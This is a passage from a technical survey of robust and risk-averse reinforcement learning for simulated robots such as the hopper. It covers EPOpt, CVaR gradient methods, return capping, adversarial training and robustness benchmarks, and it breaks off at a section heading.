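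| ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| ε = 0.75 | 3,133 | 1,005 | 1,516 | 2,187 | 3,363 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| ε = 0.4 | 3,126 | 1,013 | 1,241 | 3,114 | 3,412 |
| ε = 0.3 | 3,121 | 1,461 | 1,635 | 3,251 | 3,395 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

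If returns below 2,500 count as falls, the policy trained on a single simulator fell in more than half of the tests. Domain randomization (ε = 1) reduced this to between 25 and 50 per cent, and training with ε = 0.1 reduced it to between 5 and 10 per cent.

Randomizing the simulator accounts for the whole gain in the mean. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduces the mean by 5 per cent and more than doubles the 10th percentile. The 5th percentile improves much less and remains far below 2,500, so the policy still fails in the hardest cases. Lowering ε further to 0.05 barely raises the 5th percentile and makes every other figure in the table worse. At that setting, each update uses only 12 episodes, which may be too few for the policy to learn to handle the hardest cases.

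The lower percentiles do not improve steadily as ε falls. For example, the 5th percentile is lower at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 1. Rajeswaran and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be noise. They found a similar gain in robustness on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. All these results date from 2016 and come from a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. With larger batches, a small ε would leave more episodes to learn from and might work better.

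### Leaving out the torso mass

In a further test, every training simulator had a torso mass of 6, and only friction, damping and inertia varied. The ε = 0.1 policy still worked across a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied in training.

This is some evidence that robustness extends beyond the parameters varied in training. However, the comparison was with a policy trained on a single simulator, not with an ε = 1 policy, so randomization alone might have produced the same benefit. A wrong torso mass is also a milder modeling error than ignoring the flex in a leg. Varying the joint inertia already teaches the policy that the same torque can produce different accelerations, which is part of the effect of changing the torso mass.

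### Updating the distribution from a few episodes

EPOpt can also revise P using data from the target machine. After each episode there, the algorithm draws many candidate values of ξ from a sampling distribution S and gives each one a weight proportional to

(probability of the observed motion given ξ) × P(ξ)/S(ξ).

The first factor is the product, over all time steps, of the simulator's probability for the observed next state. The algorithm fits a new Gaussian to the weighted candidates, trains the policy on it, and runs another episode on the target.

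Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this with a target whose mass and friction were very unlikely under the initial distribution. The return exceeded 2,500 after five episodes on the target, and the policy was good after 11. They estimate that TRPO would need more than 20,000 target episodes to reach the same level without a simulator. But the target was a simulated hopper from the same family, so some value of ξ could explain its motion exactly. They also warn that the sampling takes much more computation as the number of parameters grows. The method can also fail if candidates are drawn from P and P gives the true value very low probability. They avoided this in the test by drawing candidates uniformly.

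### Why learning from failures is slow

CVaR policy gradients use only a fraction α of the episodes, often 1 to 5 per cent in practice, and discard the rest. Besides this loss of data, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a problem they call blindness to success. The discarded episodes have the highest returns, so the learner may never train on the behaviour it should adopt.

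Their main example is the Guarded Maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. That path has the highest average return, but a longer path around the zone has a higher CVaR at level 0.05. During training, a standard CVaR learner took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but these were never among the worst 5 per cent, so they didn't contribute to any update.

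In most updates, the worst episodes had reached neither the goal nor the guard, and all of them returned exactly −32. The cut-off Q was then also −32, every factor R − Q was zero, and the policy stopped changing. Greenberg and colleagues show how hard it is to escape from such a state by chance. If a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return, and β exceeds α, the probability of getting any useful update in n attempts with N episodes each is at most

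n exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, this bound is below one in ten million even for a million updates. Larger batches lower it further because they give a more accurate estimate of the cut-off.

The hopper's returns vary continuously, so its gradient doesn't vanish in this way. But an untrained hopper's worst episodes are all early falls, which contain little information about how to hop. EPOpt's first phase, with ε = 1, avoids this problem by training on every episode. Such a phase doesn't help in the maze, where Greenberg and colleagues found that ordinary training leads the policy to the short path and the CVaR phase doesn't lead it away again.

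### Drawing hard cases more often

Their remedy, CeSoR, lowers α gradually from 1 to its target over the first 80 per cent of training, so that early updates include successes. It also uses a sampler that learns which conditions produce low returns and draws them more often. In the maze, these are episodes with an expensive guard. To correct for the oversampling, CeSoR weights each episode by the ratio of its conditions' original probability to their new one. One episode in five still comes from the original distribution, in case other conditions become harder as the policy changes.

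In the Guarded Maze, CeSoR needed both the gradual change in α and the sampler to learn the long path. With only the gradual change, the policy learned the short path, and with only the sampler, it still did not learn the long path. In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. With α = 0.01, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28 per cent lower than the alternatives'. The standard CVaR learner did worse than average-case training even on CVaR, the measure it was designed to improve.

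CeSoR requires control over the conditions, which an engineer has when choosing simulator parameters. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* applies the same idea to whole tasks with an algorithm called RoML, which oversamples the tasks with low returns. RoML consistently improved robustness in the continuous-control experiments where CVaR-ML had failed. In some experiments it also raised the average return.

Finding the hard simulators still takes many episodes. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) therefore train a network to predict each simulator's difficulty from earlier results (*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*). The learner draws a large pool of candidate simulators and runs episodes only in those predicted to be hardest. If the predictions are good, choosing 24 candidates from a pool of 240 means training on about the worst tenth.

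The difficulty ranking changes as the policy learns. Once a hopper can carry a heavy torso, slippery ground may become the harder case. Wen and colleagues show that a predictor of current difficulty has an additional error of up to LηG after the next update, where η is the step size, G limits the size of the gradient, and L measures how quickly difficulty changes with the policy's weights. Their predictor uses the latest batch to forecast difficulty after the update. If it captures the trend, the remaining error from the update scales with η² instead of η. Wen and colleagues report better sample efficiency and tail performance on simulated domain randomization benchmarks.

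### Keeping the successful episodes

Another way to avoid blindness to success is to learn from every episode but ignore how far a return exceeds some cap. Mead and colleagues call this return capping. It is based on another formula for CVaR,

CVaR at level α = max over y of [ y − (1/α) E[max(y − R, 0)] ],

where R is the return of a single episode and the best y is the cut-off q(α). Suppose C is the cut-off of the policy with the highest CVaR. Since min(R, C) equals C − max(C − R, 0), maximizing E[min(R, C)] also gives a policy with the highest CVaR. With a cap of 2,900, a hopper earns nothing extra for returning 3,700 instead of 3,000 in an easy simulator, but it gets full credit for turning a fall into a return of 2,900.

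The right cap is unknown before training, so the algorithm moves C gradually towards the current policy's cut-off and never lets it drop below a chosen minimum. Mead and colleagues tested this on a harder version of the Guarded Maze, with no limit on the total step penalty. All six training runs with return capping learned the long path, compared with two of six with CVaR-PPO, which applies a modern policy gradient method to the worst episodes, and none with the standard CVaR gradient. In a version of the maze with discrete positions, CVaR-PPO also learned the long path reliably, but return capping learned it in about half as many steps.

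Results in both mazes depended heavily on the minimum cap. The value the theory recommends worked worst, because the policy settled on the short path before it discovered the long one. A low minimum worked better because any path with a return above it scored the same at first, so the policy kept exploring. In a modified version of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, a low minimum did not work consistently. Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of a policy trained for the average, which took an extra 400,000 steps to learn.

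*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second gradient, which uses all the data, to the standard CVaR gradient. CVaR is the average of the return's quantiles up to level α. Each quantile satisfies a recursion from one step to the next, similar to the Bellman equation, so the learner can estimate it from every step of every episode. The two gradients are for equivalent forms of the same objective, so combining them does not change the objective.

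Luo and Delage compared methods over ten training runs on a maze, Lunar Lander and an inverted pendulum. Only the combined gradient both achieved high returns and consistently avoided the risky option in all three. Return capping also achieved high returns but did not always avoid the risk. In the maze, however, Luo and Delage set its cap to the theoretically correct value, which Mead and colleagues had found to work worst in their own mazes, so the comparison there may understate how well return capping can perform. Luo and Delage also leave open whether their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

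Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, improve an exact method that Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011. The older method keeps track of the total reward so far and gives the learner a single reward at the end, equal to minus the shortfall from a target C. Muni and colleagues spread this reward over the episode. If R(t) is the total after step t, then without discounting the learner receives

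max(C − R(t−1), 0) − max(C − R(t), 0)

at step t. This is exactly the step reward in return capping. The methods differ in how they choose C. Mead and colleagues estimate it during training, while Muni and colleagues solve the problem for a whole grid of targets in one run and then select the best target for any α.

The learning algorithm provably converges for finite problems if it tries every action in every state often enough. The loss in CVaR from using a grid with spacing Δ is at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, this bound is 9,900Δ, so a small α may require a very fine grid. In the paper's test, a robot crossed a small map with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for each crater. As α decreased, the robot switched to a longer route with fewer craters, and at small α its CVaR was higher than that of the average-case policy. The experiments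 used tables of values, not neural networks, so they do not show whether the method works on a robot with continuous states, such as the hopper.

The experiments on these last three methods mostly involve randomness within a single environment, such as random fees, noisy rewards or slips. They show that a learner can optimize CVaR with less data, but they do not test robustness to unknown masses or friction. Like EPOpt, return capping uses single-episode returns, so it does not separate low returns caused by bad parameters from those caused by bad luck.

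### Ranking plans by their worst simulated cost

Pessimism can hide successes even when the algorithm discards no simulations. Esteban, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization*, studied Push-T, a task where a small round pusher must slide a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. Their controller repeatedly generates 128 random half-second plans, simulates them, and carries out the first action of the best one, rather than learning a policy.

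The controller simulated each plan in up to 64 models with different friction, contact properties, masses and motor strengths. Esteban and colleagues ranked the plans by their average, highest or lowest cost over these models. They then ran the chosen actions in another simulator, whose parameters came from the same distribution but were not given to the controller.

Over 20 trials of seven seconds each, ranking by the highest cost generally did worst, and the block often stalled before reaching the target. Using more models made this worse. Ranking by the lowest cost had the best or nearly the best mean cost throughout, and it did best with around 16 models. Ranking by the average fell in between.

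Esteban and colleagues suggest that this happens because few plans make useful contact with the block. Suppose one plan costs 1, 8 and 9 in three models, and another costs 4 in all three. The first pushes the block successfully in one model and misses in the others, while the second is mediocre in every model. Ranking by either the highest or the average cost selects the second plan. Ranking by the lowest cost selects the first, which has a chance of moving the block closer to the target, and the controller can correct a miss when it plans again soon afterward.

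They illustrate this with a cost curve that shifts slightly from model to model. Taking the highest cost over the models narrows the valleys in the curve, so random plans are less likely to land in one. Taking the lowest cost widens them, although too much widening can hide where the true minimum is. This explanation for why the rankings differ is a hypothesis that the experiment did not test separately.

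Esteban and colleagues call their results extremely preliminary. They tried one task and one planning algorithm, entirely in simulation, and did not test CVaR. A missed push in this task wastes little more than time, so we can infer little from the results about tasks in which a single mistake can destroy the robot. The results also don't show whether the same effect occurs in policy learning, where a policy can train on optimistic or average returns first and on the worst cases later.

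## Benchmarks of randomized, adversarial and risk-averse training

A paper that introduces a training method usually compares it with one or two alternatives on tasks its authors chose. A benchmark tests many methods on the same tasks, which shows whether an advantage holds outside the original paper. Many of the benchmarked methods train the policy against a second learner.

### A learned adversary that pushes the robot

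Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, RARL, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. An adversary network observes the robot's state and applies a force to chosen parts of its body at every time step, such as the foot of the hopper. The policy earns the usual reward and the adversary earns the negative of it. They train in turns, with one held fixed while the other learns. The adversary has to keep learning because the policy could otherwise adapt to one pattern of pushes.

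Like H-infinity control, the method treats a model error as a disturbance. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force opposing motion at the point of contact. A policy that withstands every such force should therefore withstand errors in parameters that nobody thought to vary.

In practice, this holds only for errors the adversary is strong enough to reproduce. Adding 1 kilogram to the torso adds about 10 newtons of weight, but one later benchmark limits the hopper's adversary to 5 newtons, applied at the foot. The adversary can also change its push from step to step in ways that no fixed mass or friction could produce, like the adversary in a robust MDP.

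Pinto and colleagues compare the force limit to the level α in CVaR because a stronger adversary produces worse episodes, but no formula converts newtons into α. They warn that large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can make the task impossible, as happened with the hopper in Dennis and colleagues' experiment.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) trained 50 policies for each of five simulated tasks. When tested without disturbances, RARL's policies had higher average returns than ordinary TRPO policies on four tasks and similar returns on the fifth. The TRPO policies had trained in a single undisturbed simulator, so this result doesn't show whether a learned adversary is better than random variation.

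### Why alternating updates can fail

Zhang, Hu and Başar showed in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that this alternation can fail to converge even for linear systems with quadratic cost. The boat from the discussion of H-infinity control illustrates why.

Suppose the motor gives the boat a velocity of −kx and the adversary adds a current Lx, where x is the distance from the mooring. The adversary pays γ² per unit of disturbance energy, with γ² = 1.5. If the boat starts at distance 1 and L is below k, the adversary's score is

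(1 + k² − 1.5L²) / (2(k − L)).

The game has a solution at k = 1.73 and L = 1.15. But if training starts without an adversary, the policy first learns the LQG gain, k = 1. The adversary's score then increases with L and goes to infinity as L approaches 1, where the current cancels the motor and the boat never returns. The policy's cost is then infinite, so the policy has no gradient to learn from.

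If training starts at k = 1.5 instead, the adversary's best response is L = 1.21, the policy's best response to that is k = 1.73, and both soon converge to the solution. The adversary has a finite best response only if k exceeds √2, or about 1.41, so alternation works here only if the policy is already robust when the adversary starts to learn.

RARL limits the adversary's force instead of penalizing it, but a similar imbalance can arise. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), RARL's adversary can converge faster than the policy, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training.

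### Adversaries that change actions or parameters

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor proposed the noisy action robust MDP, or NR-MDP, in 2019. Its adversary interferes with the policy's actions. The robot carries out

(1 − p) × the policy's action + p × the adversary's action,

where p limits the interference. With p = 0.1, an adversary that always chooses the opposite torque reduces the policy's torque by 20 per cent, which imitates a weak motor. It can imitate a change in mass only as far as joint torques allow.

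Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, train the policy against several adversaries. A policy trained against a single adversary can specialize, for example by always leaning into a push from the left. A population makes this harder and, according to Zouitine and colleagues, also makes training less likely to settle at a point that does not solve the game.

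M2TD3, which Tanabe, Sato and colleagues published in 2022, instead searches for simulator parameters under which the policy performs badly. It builds on TD3, a standard algorithm that trains the policy alongside a critic, a network that predicts the return that follows an action in a given state. In M2TD3, the critic also takes the simulator parameters ξ as an input. An adversary moves ξ within the uncertainty set in the direction that lowers the predicted return, while training adjusts the policy to raise it. Only the critic needs to know ξ, so the finished policy can run on a robot whose mass and friction are unknown.

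### EPOpt against plain training

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018), an early benchmark, tested EPOpt on six tasks, including the hopper and the half-cheetah. Each task had three versions. The first kept the physical parameters at their default values. The second drew them uniformly from a box around those values at the start of each episode. The third drew them only from more extreme values outside that box.

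They compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with and without EPOpt. Training without EPOpt on the second version is domain randomization, so the comparison tests whether EPOpt, which keeps only the worst episodes, improves on domain randomization.

In general, plain A2C and PPO generalized better than their EPOpt versions, and they coped fairly well with parameters similar to those in training. EPOpt helped, both inside and outside the training range, only when it was combined with PPO, continuous actions and one of the two network designs tested. This algorithm and action type are close to those of the original experiments, in which EPOpt used a policy gradient method to control continuous torques. The results are therefore consistent with those of Rajeswaran and colleagues, but they show that EPOpt's benefit depends on the setting.

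Packer and colleagues also tested RL², which trains a policy with memory over several episodes in the same simulator so that it can learn to identify that simulator's dynamics. RL² was difficult to train and performed worse than the other algorithms given the same resources. Memory has a theoretical advantage, but this does not guarantee that training will produce a policy that uses it well.

### RRLS

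Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on five of the six tasks in RRLS. These five involve a half-cheetah, a hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant and a humanoid that has to stand up. Three physical parameters varied in each task. For the hopper, these were ground friction from 0.1 to 3, torso mass from 0.1 to 3 and thigh mass from 0.1 to 4.

All five methods were built on TD3, and each had ten training runs of five million steps per task. Zouitine and colleagues then ran the policies on an evenly spaced grid covering the uncertainty set, with five episodes at each point. The worst-case score is the lowest return on the grid and the average-case score is the mean over it. To combine tasks, they rescaled each return v to

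(v − return of plain TD3) / |return of M2TD3 − return of plain TD3|.

Plain TD3, trained in the standard simulator, therefore scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 by definition. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Worst-case score | Average-case score |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
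| Plain TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.60 | 0.00 ± 0.68 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

M2TD3 does best on worst-case performance and randomization does best on average performance, which are the measures they were designed for. The raw returns show how reliable these results are on each task.

| Task | Randomization, worst case | M2TD3, worst case | Randomization, average | M2TD3, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
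| Ant | 20 ± 395 | 2,323 ± 649 | 7,501 ± 143 | 5,577 ± 317 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,211 ± 916 | 2,032 ± 410 | 6,170 ± 443 | 4,001 ± 315 |
| Hopper | 245 ± 167 | 274 ± 132 | 1,688 ± 226 | 1,193 ± 255 |
| Humanoid | 64,887 ± 30,049 | 71,901 ± 24,317 | 110,940 ± 22,396 | 109,598 ± 12,992 |
| Walker | 1,318 ± 778 | 2,214 ± 1,330 | 4,611 ± 463 | 4,311 ± 878 |

With ten runs per method, M2TD3's worst-case advantage over randomization is clear only on the ant. On the walker, the difference is less than two standard errors. The ant and the humanoid together account for about four fifths of M2TD3's overall lead, but on the humanoid the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Randomization's average-case advantage is better supported, with clear differences on the ant, the half-cheetah and the hopper.

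The hopper's worst-case returns are also very low: the best method reaches only 274, far below the 2,500 that indicated steady hopping in the EPOpt experiments. A score of 1.00 on this task therefore means that the hopper falls slightly later than with the other methods. Because the grid includes very slippery ground, some of these simulators may be too hard for any policy, and the worst-case score would then compare policies where none can succeed.

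Plain TD3 also has a disadvantage on the hopper because it was trained with the standard torso mass of 3.53, which lies outside the tested range of 0.1 to 3.

RARL has a higher worst-case score than plain TD3 on all five tasks, but a lower average score on three of them. The text of the RRLS paper partly contradicts its results table on how RARL compares with randomization. In the table, randomization has the higher worst-case score on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, and RARL has the higher one on the ant and humanoid.

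The NR-MDP results show that a policy can be robust to one kind of disturbance but not to another. On the hopper, the policy learned to cope with altered torques in the standard simulator, returning about 3,140 against the adversary it had trained with. Over the grid of masses and frictions, however, the NR-MDP policies averaged 340 and returned only 6 at the worst point.

### Pessimistic critics under randomization

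Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*, make TD3 cautious without an adversary. An ordinary critic learns the average of the returns that may follow an action. Theirs learns an expectile, which gives disappointing outcomes more weight. The expectile of X at level τ is the number m for which

τ E[max(X − m, 0)] = (1 − τ) E[max(m − X, 0)].

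At τ = 0.5, the expectile is the mean. For the earlier hopper step with a 1 per cent chance of a fall and a mean value of 99, the expectile at τ = 0.2 is about 96.1, which is the average if the odds of a fall are four times as high. For τ below 0.5, the expectile is the worst average over an ambiguity set in which the adversary may change the relative odds of any two outcomes by a factor of up to (1 − τ)/τ.

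To use this with domain randomization, Clavier and colleagues draw simulators uniformly and change only the critic's loss function. Their stated objective averages over simulators and is pessimistic about randomness within each one. However, the critic does not receive the simulator parameters ξ, so when the same state and action lead to different outcomes in different simulators, it treats that variation as randomness too. When the physics is nearly deterministic, most of the critic's pessimism is probably about the unknown parameters.

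They tested the method on the same five tasks with one, two or three uncertain parameters, which makes fifteen settings. Pessimistic randomization had a higher worst-case return than M2TD3 in nine of them and a higher average return in fourteen. Compared with plain randomization, it had a higher worst-case return in ten settings and a higher average return in eight. The hopper with three uncertain parameters shows the largest relative gain in average return over M2TD3:

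| Method | Average return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization with expectile critic | 2,210 | 390 |
| Plain randomization | 1,500 | 210 |
| M2TD3 | 850 | 280 |

Pessimistic training therefore doesn't always lower average performance. On unstable robots such as the hopper, avoiding falls can raise the average as well. On the more stable half-cheetah, plain randomization had the highest average return in all three settings and the highest worst-case return in two.

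Clavier and colleagues tuned the expectile method's level, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. They also have a way to choose the level automatically during training, but it does not work with randomization because it can't separate the level's effect on the return from the effect of a new simulator.

These results also cast doubt on the clearest finding in RRLS. For the ant with three uncertain parameters, Clavier and colleagues report that M2TD3 had a worst-case return of about 100 and an average of 2,660, compared with 2,323 and 5,577 in RRLS. The two papers share several authors, and both appeared in June 2024, followed the M2TD3 paper's choice of tasks and used ten runs of five million steps. M2TD3 still had a better worst case than randomization in both, but such a large difference between the papers suggests that details of the implementation or test can matter more than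 the choice of objective.

### The worst point of a grid

In these benchmarks, "worst case" means the lowest average return at any point of a test grid. Clavier and colleagues used ten evenly spaced values per parameter, so a test with three parameters had 1,000 points. Such a grid can miss a failure that lies between its points. If it includes the ends of each range, neighbouring values are one ninth of the range apart, and a cube-shaped failure region that just fits between them fills about 0.14 per cent of the set. But the grid then also tests the extreme corners, which random draws seldom come close to.

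Sampling noise also biases the minimum downward. Suppose a policy has a true average return of 3,000 at all 1,000 points, and the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of 500. With 30 episodes per point, the measured averages have a standard error of about 91, and the lowest of the 1,000 will typically be about 300 below the true value. The error is larger for a policy with more variable returns, so this measure penalizes variation between episodes as well as sensitivity to the parameters.

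RRLS uses the same uncertainty set for training and testing. Randomization and M2TD3 therefore train on the kinds of simulators used in the test, while plain TD3 and NR-MDP train only on the standard one. The benchmark is a fair test of how well each method optimizes its objective over a known family, but not of robustness to anything outside that family.

### RobustRLlib

Later benchmarks test more kinds of change. Robust-Gymnasium (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers disturbances to observations, actions, dynamics and rewards in many control and robotics tasks. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *RobustRLlib* that Robust-Gymnasium evaluates only four robust algorithms.

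*RobustRLlib* appeared in October 2026 and includes 23 algorithms, 17 of them designed for robustness. Neither it nor RRLS includes EPOpt or any other method that selects the simulators with the lowest returns, so neither suite has a counterpart to Packer and colleagues' 2018 comparison.

The benchmark has 273 test settings. The main comparison uses 220 of them to test 20 algorithms on locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. Half of these are for online methods, which learn by acting in a simulator, and half are for offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. Each method has five training runs, and each trained policy runs for 20 episodes per setting. On the hopper task, a score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert policy, and other tasks have similar reference points.

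The settings fall into four levels of severity. On the hopper, the mildest level multiplies gravity, the robot's body parameters or its motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, one at a time. The most severe level multiplies them by 0.6 or 1.4. Averaged over all tasks, the robust and standard methods both score lower at the most severe level than at the mildest, and the robust methods' lead shrinks from 10.3 points to 5.1.

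Part of this lead comes from the algorithms on which the robust methods are built. A comparison of each method with its own base algorithm gives smaller gains:

| Kind of robust method | Gain over its base algorithm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Online, altered simulator (randomization, RARL) | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Online, altered observations or learning rule | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Offline, altered learning rule | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
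| Offline, generated future states | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |

The online gains are clearly positive, but they come from only five pairs of methods. The first row combines one version of randomization with one version of RARL, so it does not show which gained more.

Training and test ranges differ far more here than in RRLS. On the hopper, half-cheetah and walker, randomization used training multipliers between 0.9 and 1.1. The mildest test level is at the edge of that range, and the other three are outside it. This may be one reason the lead narrows. The benchmark does not show how much of the lead a wider training range would have preserved.

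All of these scores are averages over test settings, so a method that did well in most settings and failed completely in one could still score highly. The scores are therefore weak evidence about worst-case performance, which many of the methods were designed to improve.

### Which method helps against which change

A second test applied 22 disturbances to the hopper, again separately for online and offline methods. The disturbances to its dynamics included weaker motors, motor strength that changed during the episode, and 60-newton pushes on the torso. Randomization combined with SAC, a standard algorithm that reuses old experience, scored highest against changes in dynamics and against short delays in the control loop, though it had not trained with delays.

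SAC probably contributed to this result, because algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally scored higher on the locomotion tasks than those that learn only from recent episodes, such as PPO.

The ATLA-SA method did best against disturbed observations and actions. It trains PPO against an adversary that falsifies the policy's observations, and penalizes the policy for reacting strongly to small changes in them. It also gives the policy a memory of 100 steps. ATLA-SA trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for plain PPO and one million for randomized SAC. Any of these differences could explain its strong results.

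*RobustRLlib* concludes that methods do not reliably do best under the changes they were designed for. For example, ATLA-SA succeeds against disturbed actions, although its adversary alters only observations.

Combining several changes hurt performance more than any one of them alone. In the combined test, the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline method both fell below half of their normal scores. On the hopper, a delay of one or two control steps removed about two thirds of the score, because a late correction can make a balancing robot fall. The combined test did not include randomized SAC, which had been the most robust to delay alone.

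The combined test on a robot arm that pushes an object is extremely demanding. It takes its list of changes from Peng and colleagues, but they multiplied the masses of the arm's links by factors from 0.25 to 4, while this test uses factors from 0.03 to 32. A low score in these conditions is weak evidence that a method would fail on an ordinary robot.

Robots that rely on cameras may be affected more by changes in image quality than by changes in physical parameters. The benchmark also tested a large model that turns images and instructions into movements and had been trained to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95 per cent of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33 per cent under the strongest image blur.

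### High scores that violate safety limits

The last set of experiments measured safety separately from performance. In one task, a simulated robot arm succeeded if it opened a drawer by more than 30 centimetres. An episode counted as safe if the total penalty for approaching or exceeding the joints' limits stayed below 20. Fourteen test conditions set friction, cabinet mass, arm stiffness, damping or delay outside the training ranges.

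Two of the five methods tested, RAMU and SPiDR, take this cost into account during training. RAMU trains in the standard simulator but generates several altered next states at each step. It gives the worse ones more weight when it estimates future rewards and costs, much as risk measures such as CVaR do. SPiDR trains in randomized simulators. At each step, it also predicts the next state under several other parameter values and adds a penalty to the cost when the predictions differ. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations where the unknown parameters matter most.

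Randomized PPO and SPiDR both opened the drawer in 99.6 per cent of episodes. SPiDR stayed within the cost budget in 84 per cent of episodes, and randomized PPO in none.

On a simulated humanoid, good performance likewise did not guarantee safety. The two policies with the highest returns under altered physics stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

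The drawer result shows that a success rate can be misleading, but it does not show that randomization is unsafe. Randomized PPO was trained without a cost budget, so its training did not discourage exceeding one. SPiDR had both a budget and an extra penalty for uncertainty, and the test does not separate their effects. Separating them would require a third policy, trained in the same randomized simulators with the same budget but without the penalty.

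## Experiments that vary the training distribution

The benchmarks above mostly compare training methods over given parameter ranges. An engineer can also keep the objective fixed and change the training distribution P. Engineers often set P by entering a range for each parameter and accepting the default sampling method. That choice also determines which failures training will tolerate, even if the engineer doesn't notice.

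### How sampling weights a range

The hopper's torso mass in the EPOpt experiments lies between 3 and 9. The table compares four reasonable ways to sample that range.

| Distribution on 3 to 9 | Draws below 3.5 | Draws above 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in mass | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian, mean 6, standard deviation 1.5, truncated | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Uniform in the logarithm of mass | 14.0% | 5.2% |
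| Uniform in 1/mass | 21.4% | 2.9% |

An engineer could defend any of the three uniform distributions as neutral. Sampling the logarithm of mass uniformly gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so half the draws lie below 5.2. Sampling 1/mass uniformly makes sense if acceleration matters, because the acceleration produced by a given force is proportional to 1/mass.

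Suppose a gait fails only above a mass of 8.5, where it loses 1,000 points, and a cautious gait avoids this failure but loses 40 points in every simulator. The cautious gait has the higher mean return if the failure lowers the other gait's mean by more than 40 points. The failure lowers it by 83 points if mass is uniform, 52 if log mass is uniform, 29 if 1/mass is uniform, and 26 under the Gaussian. Average-case training therefore removes the failure only under the first two distributions, although all four cover the same range.

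The differences between uniform and Gaussian sampling multiply when a failure requires several extreme values at once. Four independent, uniformly distributed parameters all fall in the worst tenth of their ranges once in 10,000 draws on average. Under the Gaussians that Rajeswaran and colleagues used for mass, friction, damping and inertia, this happens about once in 470,000 draws. They drew 48,000 simulators over 200 training iterations. Uniform sampling would have produced about five such simulators on average, while the Gaussians had about a 10 per cent chance of producing any.

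### When the uniform distribution is the cautious choice

Control theorists have a formal argument for testing with uniform draws. In *The uniform distribution*, Barmish and Lagoa (1997) consider a controller that may face parameters outside the range where classical theory guarantees its performance. To bound the risk without knowing how the parameters are distributed, they look for the distribution, within a broad class, that gives the lowest probability of success.

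The uniform distribution gives the lowest success rate of any distribution in which the parameters are independent, stay within fixed ranges, and each have a density that is symmetric about the nominal value and never increases with distance from it. This holds if the set of parameter values for which the controller works is convex and symmetric about the nominal point.

With one parameter, this is because any such density is a mixture of uniform distributions on intervals centred on the nominal value, and widening an interval never raises the success rate. For example, a controller that works for torso masses from 3.5 to 8.5 succeeds in 83 per cent of uniform draws and about 95 per cent of the Gaussian ones.

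*Worst-case properties of the uniform distribution and randomized algorithms for robustness analysis* (1998) likewise finds the uniform distribution optimal under two worst-case criteria. Lagoa and Barmish survey a general version of the approach in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, with a class of distributions motivated by manufacturing.

The theorem's conditions can easily fail for a robot. If a gait fails only at masses between 5.8 and 6.2, perhaps because of a resonance, the working masses form two separate ranges. The failure rate is then 6.7 per cent under uniform sampling and 11 per cent under the Gaussian, so the uniform distribution is no longer the cautious choice. If heavier robots also tend to have worn feet, mass and friction are not independent, and both could fall in their worst tenths in up to 10 per cent of robots instead of 1 per cent. A single robot known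 to be heavier than nominal is outside the class the theorem covers. The theorem concerns testing a finished controller, so it does not show that uniform sampling is best for training.

### A comparison of five training widths

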